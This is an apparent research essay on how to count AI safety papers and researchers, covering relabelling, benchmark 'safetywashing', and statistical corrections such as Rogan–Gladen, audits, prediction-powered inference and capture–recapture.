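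Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. A third covers whatever the community around Olah's original work produces, and the loosest covers all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that money and social standing now give established NLP researchers reasons to adopt the label. That would be relabelling, but they don't measure how many researchers have done it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that academics have not broadly adopted the term. It also gives the newer community's defence that its detailed explanations offer deeper insight than earlier work.

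The word "mechanistic" alone probably has little effect on the counts. Roytburg and Miller's keyword list includes "interpretability", which matches papers with or without the extra word. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify each abstract by the work it described. But older abstracts may have described similar work differently. A 2020 paper might report a finding about how a network handles grammar, and Silva and Oduro put linguistic analysis in their general machine-learning class. A 2025 paper might describe a similar experiment as offering insight into how language models reason, which they class as safety.

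The 2020 count of safety papers on interpretability or monitoring looks low. ACL, the leading NLP conference, introduced a track for interpretability and analysis that year. Silva and Oduro's collection includes 778 ACL papers from 2020 and 751 from EMNLP, a similar conference, but only 19 papers from all the conferences that year are counted in this category. Silva and Oduro probably missed some older work of a kind that their method would accept today.

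### How much the boundary could matter

Growth rates are sensitive to missing papers in the first year, because so few papers were published that year. The table shows how Silva and Oduro's growth figure would change if their 2025 count of 1,282 were right but their 2020 count were too low.

| Safety papers in 2020 | Share of all papers in 2020 | Growth a year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (as published) | 0.5% | 107% |
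| 84 | 1.2% | 72% |
| 134 | 1.9% | 57% |
| 311 | 4.5% | 33% |

If Silva and Oduro missed even 50 papers, growth would fall to 72%. For it to fall to ETO's 33%, they would have to have missed 277, or eight for every paper they found. An error that large is hard to believe under a definition as narrow as theirs.

Mistakes in the final year's count affect measured growth much less. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness together make up a quarter of Silva and Oduro's safety papers. Even if every recent paper on attacking language models were old work in a new setting, removing a quarter of the 2025 papers and none of the 2020 papers would lower growth only to 95% a year, based on their other figures.

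### Signs of relabelling after 2023

Silva and Oduro found 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, while the total number of accepted papers rose by only 35%. Training a researcher takes years, so newcomers are unlikely to have written most of the extra 420 papers. Most more likely came from students already doing research and established researchers who had changed topic, or whose existing topic had started to count as safety.

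The falling share of papers linked to known safety organisations fits this explanation. It shows that much of the growth came from outside those organisations, but not whether the researchers took up new problems or relabelled work they were already doing.

Safety did not visibly grow at the expense of ethics, whose share of the total rose from 4.6% in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025. At the machine-learning and NLP conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, so some work there may have moved from ethics to safety. These shares are a weak test of relabelling because Silva and Oduro's rules count most work on social bias as ethics, whatever its authors call it. An ethics researcher who adopted the language of safety would therefore usually stay in the ethics count.

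Reliability and general machine learning are more likely sources. Of the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, 63% fall into those two classes. A small change in subject or wording could move some of this large body of neighbouring work into the safety class. A fall in reliability's share as safety's grew would be good evidence of such a move, but Silva and Oduro's paper doesn't give reliability's share for each year.

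The abstracts also suggest that many authors aren't advertising their work as safety. In 37% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, the abstract describes no harm. Someone who relabelled a paper to attract attention would presumably mention a danger. Many of these papers seem to count as safety because of their subject, so the counting rules matter at least as much as the authors' choice of words.

Researchers have reason to prefer the AI safety label. According to ETO, the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. The difference may come from the articles' topics or where they appear, so relabeling a paper wouldn't necessarily bring it more citations.

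Some evidence points to real growth. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023. Its definition had always included the robustness of image classifiers, so groups that merely switched from images to text could not have caused the jump, though changes in ETO's data may have contributed.

### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues studied labels using benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, they measured whether generally more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks.

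Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. From the results they calculated one capability score for each model, using the combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated any correlation below 40% as low.

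| Benchmark | A high score means the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognises objects in unusually difficult photographs | 98% |
| ETHICS | Knows everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% |
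| GCG | Resists optimised jailbreaks | −28% |
| PGD | Resists deliberately altered images | −42% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −67% |

*For the image benchmarks, ImageNet-A and PGD, Ren and colleagues used a separate set of vision models and measured capability by ordinary image-recognition accuracy.*

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by building a larger model, with no special work on safety. Researchers use GPQA, for example, to study scalable oversight, but it is also a standard test of scientific knowledge.

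Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing arises. People may assume that work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety. Companies may report safety scores to look responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure. Researchers may describe their work as safety to appeal to grantmakers. All three could increase a paper count, but Ren and colleagues don't measure how often any of them happens.

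Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks on one set of models and did not follow papers over time, so their results can't be used to remove half of the papers from a count. A property closely linked with capability can still matter for safety. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems may cause fewer accidents, but they argue that such properties will probably improve anyway, so safety researchers should focus their effort elsewhere.

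Later studies make the "half" look less certain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when models were scored on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they were scored on safe records alone. The safe-record correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested, before the sample grew to 20. Whether a benchmark seems to measure capability can thus depend on the scoring method and the choice of models.

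Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, so one label may cover several different properties. They also found that the label on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of bias, was clearly misleading, because its results agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. Ren and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem with one part of the same test.

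### Following the same authors

The best way to separate new work from renamed work would be to take researchers who wrote recent safety papers and compare what they published before 2023 with what they published afterwards. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety.

*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) tracked 4,181 researchers in a neighbouring field, natural language processing (NLP). They had each published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, with NLP making up at least half of their work, and were still publishing on it after 2020. Between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026, the average share of their papers at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points. Their share at the main NLP conferences fell by 19.2 points, although most of that went to Findings, a series for papers that those conferences consider publishable but leave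 out of the main programme.

Jurgens then estimated how much of the move to machine-learning conferences came from changes in topic and how much came from people publishing the same kind of work in different places. The second factor mattered more. Counting only papers at machine-learning conferences would therefore have overstated the growth of interest in language, because part of the increase came from the same people sending similar work there instead.

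The tracker could make this mistake with safety, because it covers only machine-learning conferences. If a researcher published a study of language models at ACL in 2020 and a similar one at ICLR in 2025, the tracker would record only the second. Silva and Oduro cover both conferences, so the move wouldn't change their total. They still found a larger rise in safety's share than the tracker did, which suggests that movement between conferences explains little of the growth. They do exclude Findings, so their count loses any papers that move there.

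Jurgens's data also show that classification can be least reliable where a field is expanding. He used a language model to decide which papers were about NLP and checked 402 of its decisions by hand. Its precision was 94% for papers at NLP conferences but 79% for those at general machine-learning conferences. Many of the misclassified papers presented general methods that happened to be tested on a language model. As testing on language models becomes standard, safety counts may increasingly include papers like these.

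### Does the newly counted work belong?

Even if many authors only switched models or adopted new words, their work may still be relevant to safety. Results from Ren and colleagues support this for research on jailbreaks. More capable models were no better at resisting the attacks Ren and colleagues tested, so progress on jailbreaks probably requires research aimed at the problem. The case is weaker for training models to give answers people prefer, since scores on the relevant benchmarks closely track capability. Much of this work falls under alignment training, which makes up 18% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted.

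The change of model can also make attacks more dangerous. Ren and colleagues found that more capable language models knew much more that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Breaking the safeguards of such a model could do far more harm than making an image classifier mistake one animal for another. They also argue that the properties people want from safe AI change over time, as some problems disappear and others get worse. On that view, the definition of AI safety should change with the most capable systems.

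How fast the field grew then depends on why the new work counts as safety research. If attacks on chatbots count because they pose the same problem as attacks on image classifiers, the older papers count too, and the field was larger in 2020 than Silva and Oduro's 34 papers suggest. If chatbots pose a new problem, the older papers can stay out and more of the growth is real, even when the same people did both kinds of work. Each view has some merit for robustness research, because the methods are similar but chatbots could do much more harm. Silva and Oduro's 107% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how fast safety work on highly capable models has grown at these conferences, but it probably exaggerates how many researchers have taken up a new subject.

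## Methods for correcting the counts

Epidemiologists, survey statisticians and ecologists have developed ways to correct imperfect counts, and most of these methods would work on counts of AI safety papers or researchers. None of the main counts includes such a correction to its total, although part of the data needed was collected for several of them.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works equally well for a keyword filter or a classifier, with safety papers in place of sick patients. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways a positive result can arise. Some of the papers a rule selects are safety papers, and the others are mistakes. If s is the share of all papers that the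 rule selects, and b, r and f are again the base rate, recall and false-positive rate, then

s = (r × b) + (f × (1 − b)).

Subtracting f from both sides gives s − f = b × (r − f), and therefore

b = (s − f) / (r − f).

In words,

true share = (selected share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

The keyword filter in the earlier example had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and it selected 670 of 10,000 papers, or 6.7%. The formula gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 2%, which is the true share. The formula cannot be used if recall equals the false-positive rate, because a rule that selects 5% of safety papers and 5% of other papers selects 5% of the collection whatever the true share.

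Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to rapid HIV tests of 225 pregnant people in East Africa. Twelve, or 5.3%, tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given false positives for 3.1% of people without HIV. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated share with HIV from 5.3% to 2.4%.

But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, more than the estimate. About 80% of the variance comes from the false-positive rate, because the separate study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. A count of AI safety papers has the same weakness because such papers are rare, so a small error in the false-positive rate changes the corrected count a lot. A test sample therefore needs a large number of papers from outside the field.

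### Why the formula gives ETO a negative share

ETO doesn't publish a false-positive rate for its safety classifier, but its other scores imply a rate of about 13% on a validation set in which 31% of the articles were on safety. The recall was 79.8%. ETO puts safety at about 2% of AI research, so the formula gives

(0.020 − 0.131) / (0.798 − 0.131) = −0.17,

or minus 17%. Using the 3% that ETO's current totals suggest gives minus 15%.

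No collection can contain a negative number of safety articles, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for the literature as a whole. The 13% false-positive rate is too high. At that rate, the classifier would have wrongly selected more than 200,000 of the roughly 1.85 million AI articles published from 2019 to 2024, but it selected only about 56,000 in total. Its false-positive rate on the actual literature must therefore be 3% or less.

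The validation set gives a higher rate because it contained many borderline cases. For example, a paper from a safety workshop can closely resemble a safety paper but fall outside ETO's definition. Most AI articles, such as one that uses photographs to detect crop disease, are much easier to reject.

A classifier's false-positive rate depends on the mix of non-safety papers it is applied to. Suppose it wrongly selects 20% of borderline papers and 0.5% of ordinary ones. If borderline papers make up 64% of the non-safety papers in the test, the false-positive rate there is 13%. If they make up 5% of the non-safety papers in the whole literature, the rate there is about 1.5%.

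Edwards and colleagues warn that an impossible result may mean the error rates don't apply to the population under study. Roytburg and Miller's keyword test has the same problem. It has a false-positive rate of 41.3% and recall of 90.67%, but only 11.6% of the papers in their collection matched either keyword list, so the formula gives minus 60%.

Some researchers set a negative result to zero. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault detection in industrial machinery, does this, but it also addresses the cause by correcting each group of recordings with a false-positive rate suited to that group. Its human reviewers had a false-positive rate of 58% in a blind test of very hard cases, but the study assumed rates of 5–10% for groups with clear sounds and 15–30% for a group with many difficult ones. Setting ETO's share to zero without a similar adjustment would imply that nobody had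 published any AI safety research.

Another option is to try a range of plausible error rates. The table does this for ETO, assuming that the classifier selects 3% of 1.85 million AI articles and that its recall of 79.8% is right.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected safety share | Corrected number of articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | about 70,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | about 58,000 |
| 1% | 2.5% | about 47,000 |
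| 2% | 1.3% | about 24,000 |
| 3% | 0% | 0 |

ETO's published total of 56,000 would be almost right if the false-positive rate were about 0.5%, because the articles the classifier missed would balance the ones it wrongly selected. At 2%, the total would be more than twice the true number. The published tests can't show which rate is closer to the actual one.

### Auditing selected and unselected papers

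The remedy is to have people read a random sample from the collection itself, including papers that the rule rejected as well as papers it selected. It is best to sample the two groups separately because safety papers are rare, and a simple random sample of 700 papers might contain only a dozen selected ones.

Suppose a classifier selects 2,000 of 100,000 papers. Readers check 200 of the selected papers and 500 of the others.

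| | Papers | Papers read | On safety | Estimated safety papers | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 2,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 1,200 | about 1,060–1,340 |
| Unselected | 98,000 | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | about 390 | about 50–1,400 |

The best estimate is about 1,590 safety papers, compared with the 2,000 that the classifier selected. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the unselected papers, because each safety paper found in the sample of 500 represents 196 papers in the full collection. The classifier's recall is an estimated 75%, but could be as low as 46% or as high as 96%.

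Even if none of the 500 papers were about safety, the unselected group could still contain up to about 700 safety papers. Reading 5,000 unselected papers instead of 500 would narrow the range to about 240–600, if the share of safety papers in the sample stayed at 0.4%.

A classifier's scores can reduce the number of articles auditors have to read to check for missed papers. ETO's model gives each article a probability, so auditors could read many of the articles that narrowly missed selection and fewer of those with very low scores. They would still need to read a fair number from the low-scoring group, because it is by far the largest and even a tiny share of missed papers there could add up to thousands.

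An outsider could carry out such an audit using ETO's open file of labels. ETO used a similar method to evaluate its classifier for research on large language models, for which it drew and labelled a random sample of papers. Its documentation describes no such sample for AI safety.

Silva and Oduro came closest to a full audit, because they tested their screen on a sample that included papers it had dropped. But a person read only the papers that their two models classified differently, and Silva and Oduro did not use the results to adjust their counts.

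The person found no case in which the screen had dropped a paper it should have kept, but only 200 of the checked papers came from the 60,916 that the screen had dropped. Even if those 200 had been a simple random sample and a person had read them all, finding no mistakes would be compatible with about 1,100 missed papers on ethics or safety. That is a large number compared with the count of safety papers, which is 2,182. The true number of missed papers may be close to zero, but the sample is too small to show it.

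### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted labels with a large number of predictions from a model. To estimate an average or a share, they use

estimate = average prediction for the unlabelled items − average error in a random labelled sample.

For a paper count, the prediction is 1 if the classifier selects a paper and 0 if it doesn't. The error is the prediction minus the true label, so a false positive counts as 1, a missed safety paper as −1, and a correct decision as 0.

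If people read a simple random sample of 1,000 of the same 100,000 papers, they might find that the classifier selected 20, of which 12 are on safety and 8 are not, and missed 4 safety papers. The average error is (8 − 4) / 1,000 = 0.4%, so the corrected estimate is the classifier's 2% minus 0.4%, which is 1.6%, or 1,600 papers. This is close to the earlier answer because an audit of the two groups is a special case of this method. Selected papers can be sampled more heavily if each paper is weighted to correct for the imbalance.

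The 95% confidence interval for a large collection is approximately

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / number of labelled papers).

In the example, the interval runs from about 920 to 2,280 papers. Without the classifier, the 16 safety papers in the labelled sample would also give an estimate of 1,600, with an interval from about 820 to 2,380. The classifier's predictions narrow the interval by only about 12% because it made 12 mistakes in a sample that contained only 16 safety papers.

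The method needs fewer labels when the predictions are more accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on the share of galaxies with spiral arms, using a computer vision model and labels from volunteers. They needed 189 labelled galaxies to show that the share was above 20%, compared with 449 when they used the labels alone. When they instead treated each model's predictions as the truth, as most counts of AI safety papers do, the resulting interval missed the true value in every application they examined.

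Poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than using none. The keyword filter that wrongly selected 490 papers and missed 20 made more than twice as many mistakes as there were safety papers. With that filter, the interval would be about 1.6 times as wide as one based on the labelled papers alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the predictions get, and uses only the labelled sample if they are useless.

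The method doesn't depend on how the model works, so it would suit a keyword list, ETO's classifier or a language model equally well. But the labelled papers must be a sample that wasn't used to build the model, because testing a model on papers used to build it usually makes it look more accurate than it is.

### Correcting a trend

A single correction for the whole period can't fix a growth rate. If an audit shows that 60% of the selected papers were chosen correctly, multiplying every year's count by 0.6 leaves the growth rate unchanged. Each year needs its own audit, because a selection rule may work better on recent papers than on old ones. The table shows a made-up example.

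| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers selected | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| Selected papers that are on safety | 60 | 800 | 13.3 times |
| Safety papers missed | 60 | 200 | 3.3 times |
| All safety papers | 120 | 1,000 | 8.3 times |

Here the raw count exaggerates growth. Checking only the selected papers would exaggerate it more, since the rule selected a larger share of irrelevant papers in 2020. Finding that the field grew about eightfold requires checking the missed papers too. Edwards and colleagues similarly advise researchers comparing groups of patients to estimate error rates separately in each group unless there is good reason to think they are equal.

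Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to carry error rates from one year to the next, which they tested by counting plankton. They used labelled images from 2013 to measure the error rates of a model that sorted underwater images into plankton and other matter, then used those rates to correct its count for 2014. The method allows plankton to make up a different share of the images in the second year, as they did here, but assumes that they look the same, so the model makes the same kinds of mistakes. With two classes, the calculation is the Rogan–Gladen formula again. The corrected interval contained the true count for 2014, while the model's raw predictions missed it.

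A classifier's error rates on AI safety papers from 2025 are a poor guide to its error rates on those from 2020, because the topics have changed. A 2020 paper might use toy problems to study how an agent pursues goals, while a 2025 paper is more likely to be about jailbreaking a chatbot. A classifier can easily recognise one and miss the other.

The first year, 2020, deserves the most attention because the growth rate is so sensitive to it, and it is also the quickest to check. Silva and Oduro's collection contains 6,946 papers from that year, of which they counted 34 as safety. Reading the other 6,912 abstracts at one minute each would take about 115 hours, or three working weeks, and would replace the weakest number in their series with one that has no sampling error. For 2025, when they counted 1,282 safety papers, a random sample would be enough.

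The definition also has to stay the same from year to year. Both 2026 counts used the same prompts for every year. If the developers later change a prompt or move to a new model, they should classify all the years again. Human auditors' standards can also shift, especially if they expect recent papers to be about safety, so it would be sensible to shuffle papers from different years and hide their dates. Keeping the definition constant doesn't determine what it should include, such as whether attacks on image classifiers count.

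The number of safety papers at conferences can rise just because the conferences are growing, so reporting safety's share of all papers alongside the count helps separate the two trends. Silva and Oduro reported both, as did *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. ETO compares growth in safety research with growth in all AI research.

Growth may also depend on how central safety must be for a paper to count. Silva and Oduro published one series from before their main-aim check and one from after it, and could have added a third for papers in which safety was the primary goal. The tracker's developers could similarly separate their counts by seven-point score, but their write-up gives no growth rates by score.

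Comparing several thresholds would help show what kind of growth took place. If the number of low-scoring papers grew much faster than the rest, many authors may just have begun to mention safety. If growth was similar at every threshold, the choice of threshold would hardly matter. Silva and Oduro's share grew faster after the stricter check, which counts against the idea that passing mentions drove the rise. But that check may also have favoured the vocabulary of recent papers, so it would need to be audited separately for each year.

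### Estimating how many people a list misses

Ecologists often can't count every animal in an area, so they catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. The share of the second group with marks shows roughly what share of the whole population they caught the first time. This method, known as capture–recapture, also works with two lists of people:

total = (people on list A × people on list B) ÷ people on both.

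Suppose list A has 300 AI safety researchers, list B has 200, and 100 people are on both. List A includes half of the people on list B, so it probably includes about half of the field, which would mean the field has about 600 people in total. The two lists include 400 different people between them, so about 200 are missing from both.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. That assumption probably doesn't hold for lists of AI safety researchers. People who work at well-known safety organisations, post on the same websites and attend the same events are easy to find and tend to appear on every list, while a university researcher who never uses the word "safety" may appear on none. The lists then overlap more than they would by chance, so the formula gives too low a total.

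In the next example, there are 1,500 researchers, two-thirds of whom work outside the safety organisations.

| | True number | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside safety organisations | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| Elsewhere | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 1,500 | 350 | 250 | about 122 |

The formula gives a total of just over 700, less than half the true number. Estimating the two groups separately removes the bias. The estimate for people inside the organisations is then exactly right, at 500. But the estimate for everyone else is 1,250 if two of them are on both lists and 833 if three are, so one more name on both lists lowers it by more than 400.

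*What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, suggests that this bias would be a real problem. It found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations holds the network together and often moves between universities and companies. These researchers would probably appear on all three of a list made from company websites, a university staff list and an author list.

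The estimated total can also be far too high if the two lists hardly overlap, as with a list of company employees and a list of professors. Failing to recognise that "J. Smith" on one list is "Jane Smith" on the other also inflates the estimate. People who have left the field cause a similar error if the lists come from different years.

Nobody seems to have used capture–recapture to estimate the number of AI safety researchers. McAleese's 2022 and 2025 lists would not be suitable, because they mostly give staff numbers rather than names. McAleese also presumably remembered the first list when making the second. A better pair might be the names on safety organisations' team pages and the names on safety papers at the large conferences, since people get onto those two lists in different ways.

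The nearest example is in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which estimated the size of the effective altruism community. About 2,500 people had answered each of the two most recent surveys, but nobody knew what share of the community they were. One calculation used Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Of its 4,400 members, 843 (19%) had taken the 2018 survey. If the survey had also reached 19% of the whole community, the community had about 13,000 people.

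Rethink Priorities distrusted this figure because many people who take the pledge may have little else to do with the community, so it estimated the 2019 survey's response rate from other groups. About 39% of people polled in an online chat for staff of effective altruism organisations had taken the survey, as had about 40% of active members of the community's online forum and 43% of regular attendees at local groups. If 40% of highly engaged people took the survey, its 926 highly engaged respondents came from a total of about 2,300.

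Less engaged people were probably less likely to answer the survey. Rethink Priorities calculated that the community would have about 4,800 members if the survey had reached 30% of the moderately engaged, and about 9,600 if it had reached 10%. Its overall estimate was 6,500, half the figure from the pledge list. An estimate for AI safety would depend at least as much on the choice of lists, since nobody knows how many researchers work on it without joining the community.

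### Telling new work from relabelled work

To measure relabelling, someone could follow a fixed set of authors and compare their abstracts from before and after 2023. The set would ideally include everyone who published several papers on a neighbouring subject, such as robustness or interpretability, between 2018 and 2022, whatever they did later. If it included only people who had recently written safety papers, nearly all of them would seem to have moved towards safety. Jurgens's study of language researchers avoided this problem by choosing people based on their earlier work.

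Readers would then compare each author's old and new abstracts, ideally with dates and phrases such as "AI safety" removed. They would need to compare the problem and the method separately, since a researcher may apply an old method to a new problem.

Suppose a count gives these authors 10 safety papers in 2020 and 60 in 2025, a sixfold rise. The readers find that 20 of the 2025 papers continue work the authors were already doing in 2020, when they wrote 20 similar papers that the count left out. Including those older papers would raise the 2020 figure to 30 and reduce the rise to twofold. Anyone who disagreed with including them could keep the sixfold figure, and it would be clear why the two figures differ.

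This approach is of little use for newcomers, who have no earlier papers to compare. Their supervisors often do, so it would make sense to compare the senior author's earlier papers too. A new student's first safety paper may continue a project the laboratory has pursued for ten years.

None of the existing counts has tracked authors in this way. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by the safety and ethics keywords in that author's papers, but they used only papers that had passed their filters. A researcher's earlier papers on ordinary image recognition would not be in the data, so the score can't show whether the researcher changed subject. A proper study would need each author's full list of publications.

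### From authors to full-time equivalents

The same publication lists could improve estimates of how many full-time researchers the safety papers represent. The person counting could weight each author by the share of their output that is on safety, instead of assuming that every author spends the same share of a year on a paper.

| Author in a given year | Safety papers | All papers | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
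| Works only on safety | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Works mainly on computer vision | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Joined one safety project | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 6 | 21 | 1.35 |

The three authors together count as 1.35 full-time researchers if they spend all their time on research. The weight should be halved for a professor who spends half the year teaching. The method works badly for people who publish little. An engineer who spends most of the year on a company's products and helps with one safety paper would get a weight of 1.00 if that was their only paper. Using several years of publications would reduce this error but not remove it. Staff who never publish would still be missing and would have to be added from another source.

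Roytburg and Miller's author scores are a first step towards such weights, but they measure the balance between safety and ethics keywords rather than how much of an author's total work is about safety. Hilton's adaptation of Leech's estimate applied a similar idea to academic computer science as a whole, using a guess at the relevant share of research instead of each person's record.

Asking people how they spend their time would be more direct. Suppose 5,000 people wrote safety papers in a year, and a random sample of 400 report spending an average of 15% of their time that year on safety. That implies 750 full-time equivalents (FTEs). If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% range would be roughly 630 to 870. Guessing how long people had spent on one year's conference papers gave a much wider range, about 320 to 1,900 FTEs.

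The range allows only for chance, but committed safety researchers would probably be more likely to reply. Suppose a tenth of the authors spend 80% of their time on safety and the rest spend 5%. The true average is then 12.5%, or 625 FTEs. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second answer the survey, the average among the replies is 28%, which would give an estimate of about 1,400 FTEs. Weighting the replies by each author's publication record would correct much of this bias, because people who published only one safety paper among many others would count for more.

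None of the main headcounts has used a time survey. Even a small one would help, especially if it included company engineers and university researchers outside the safety organisations, because their time is the hardest to estimate from public information.
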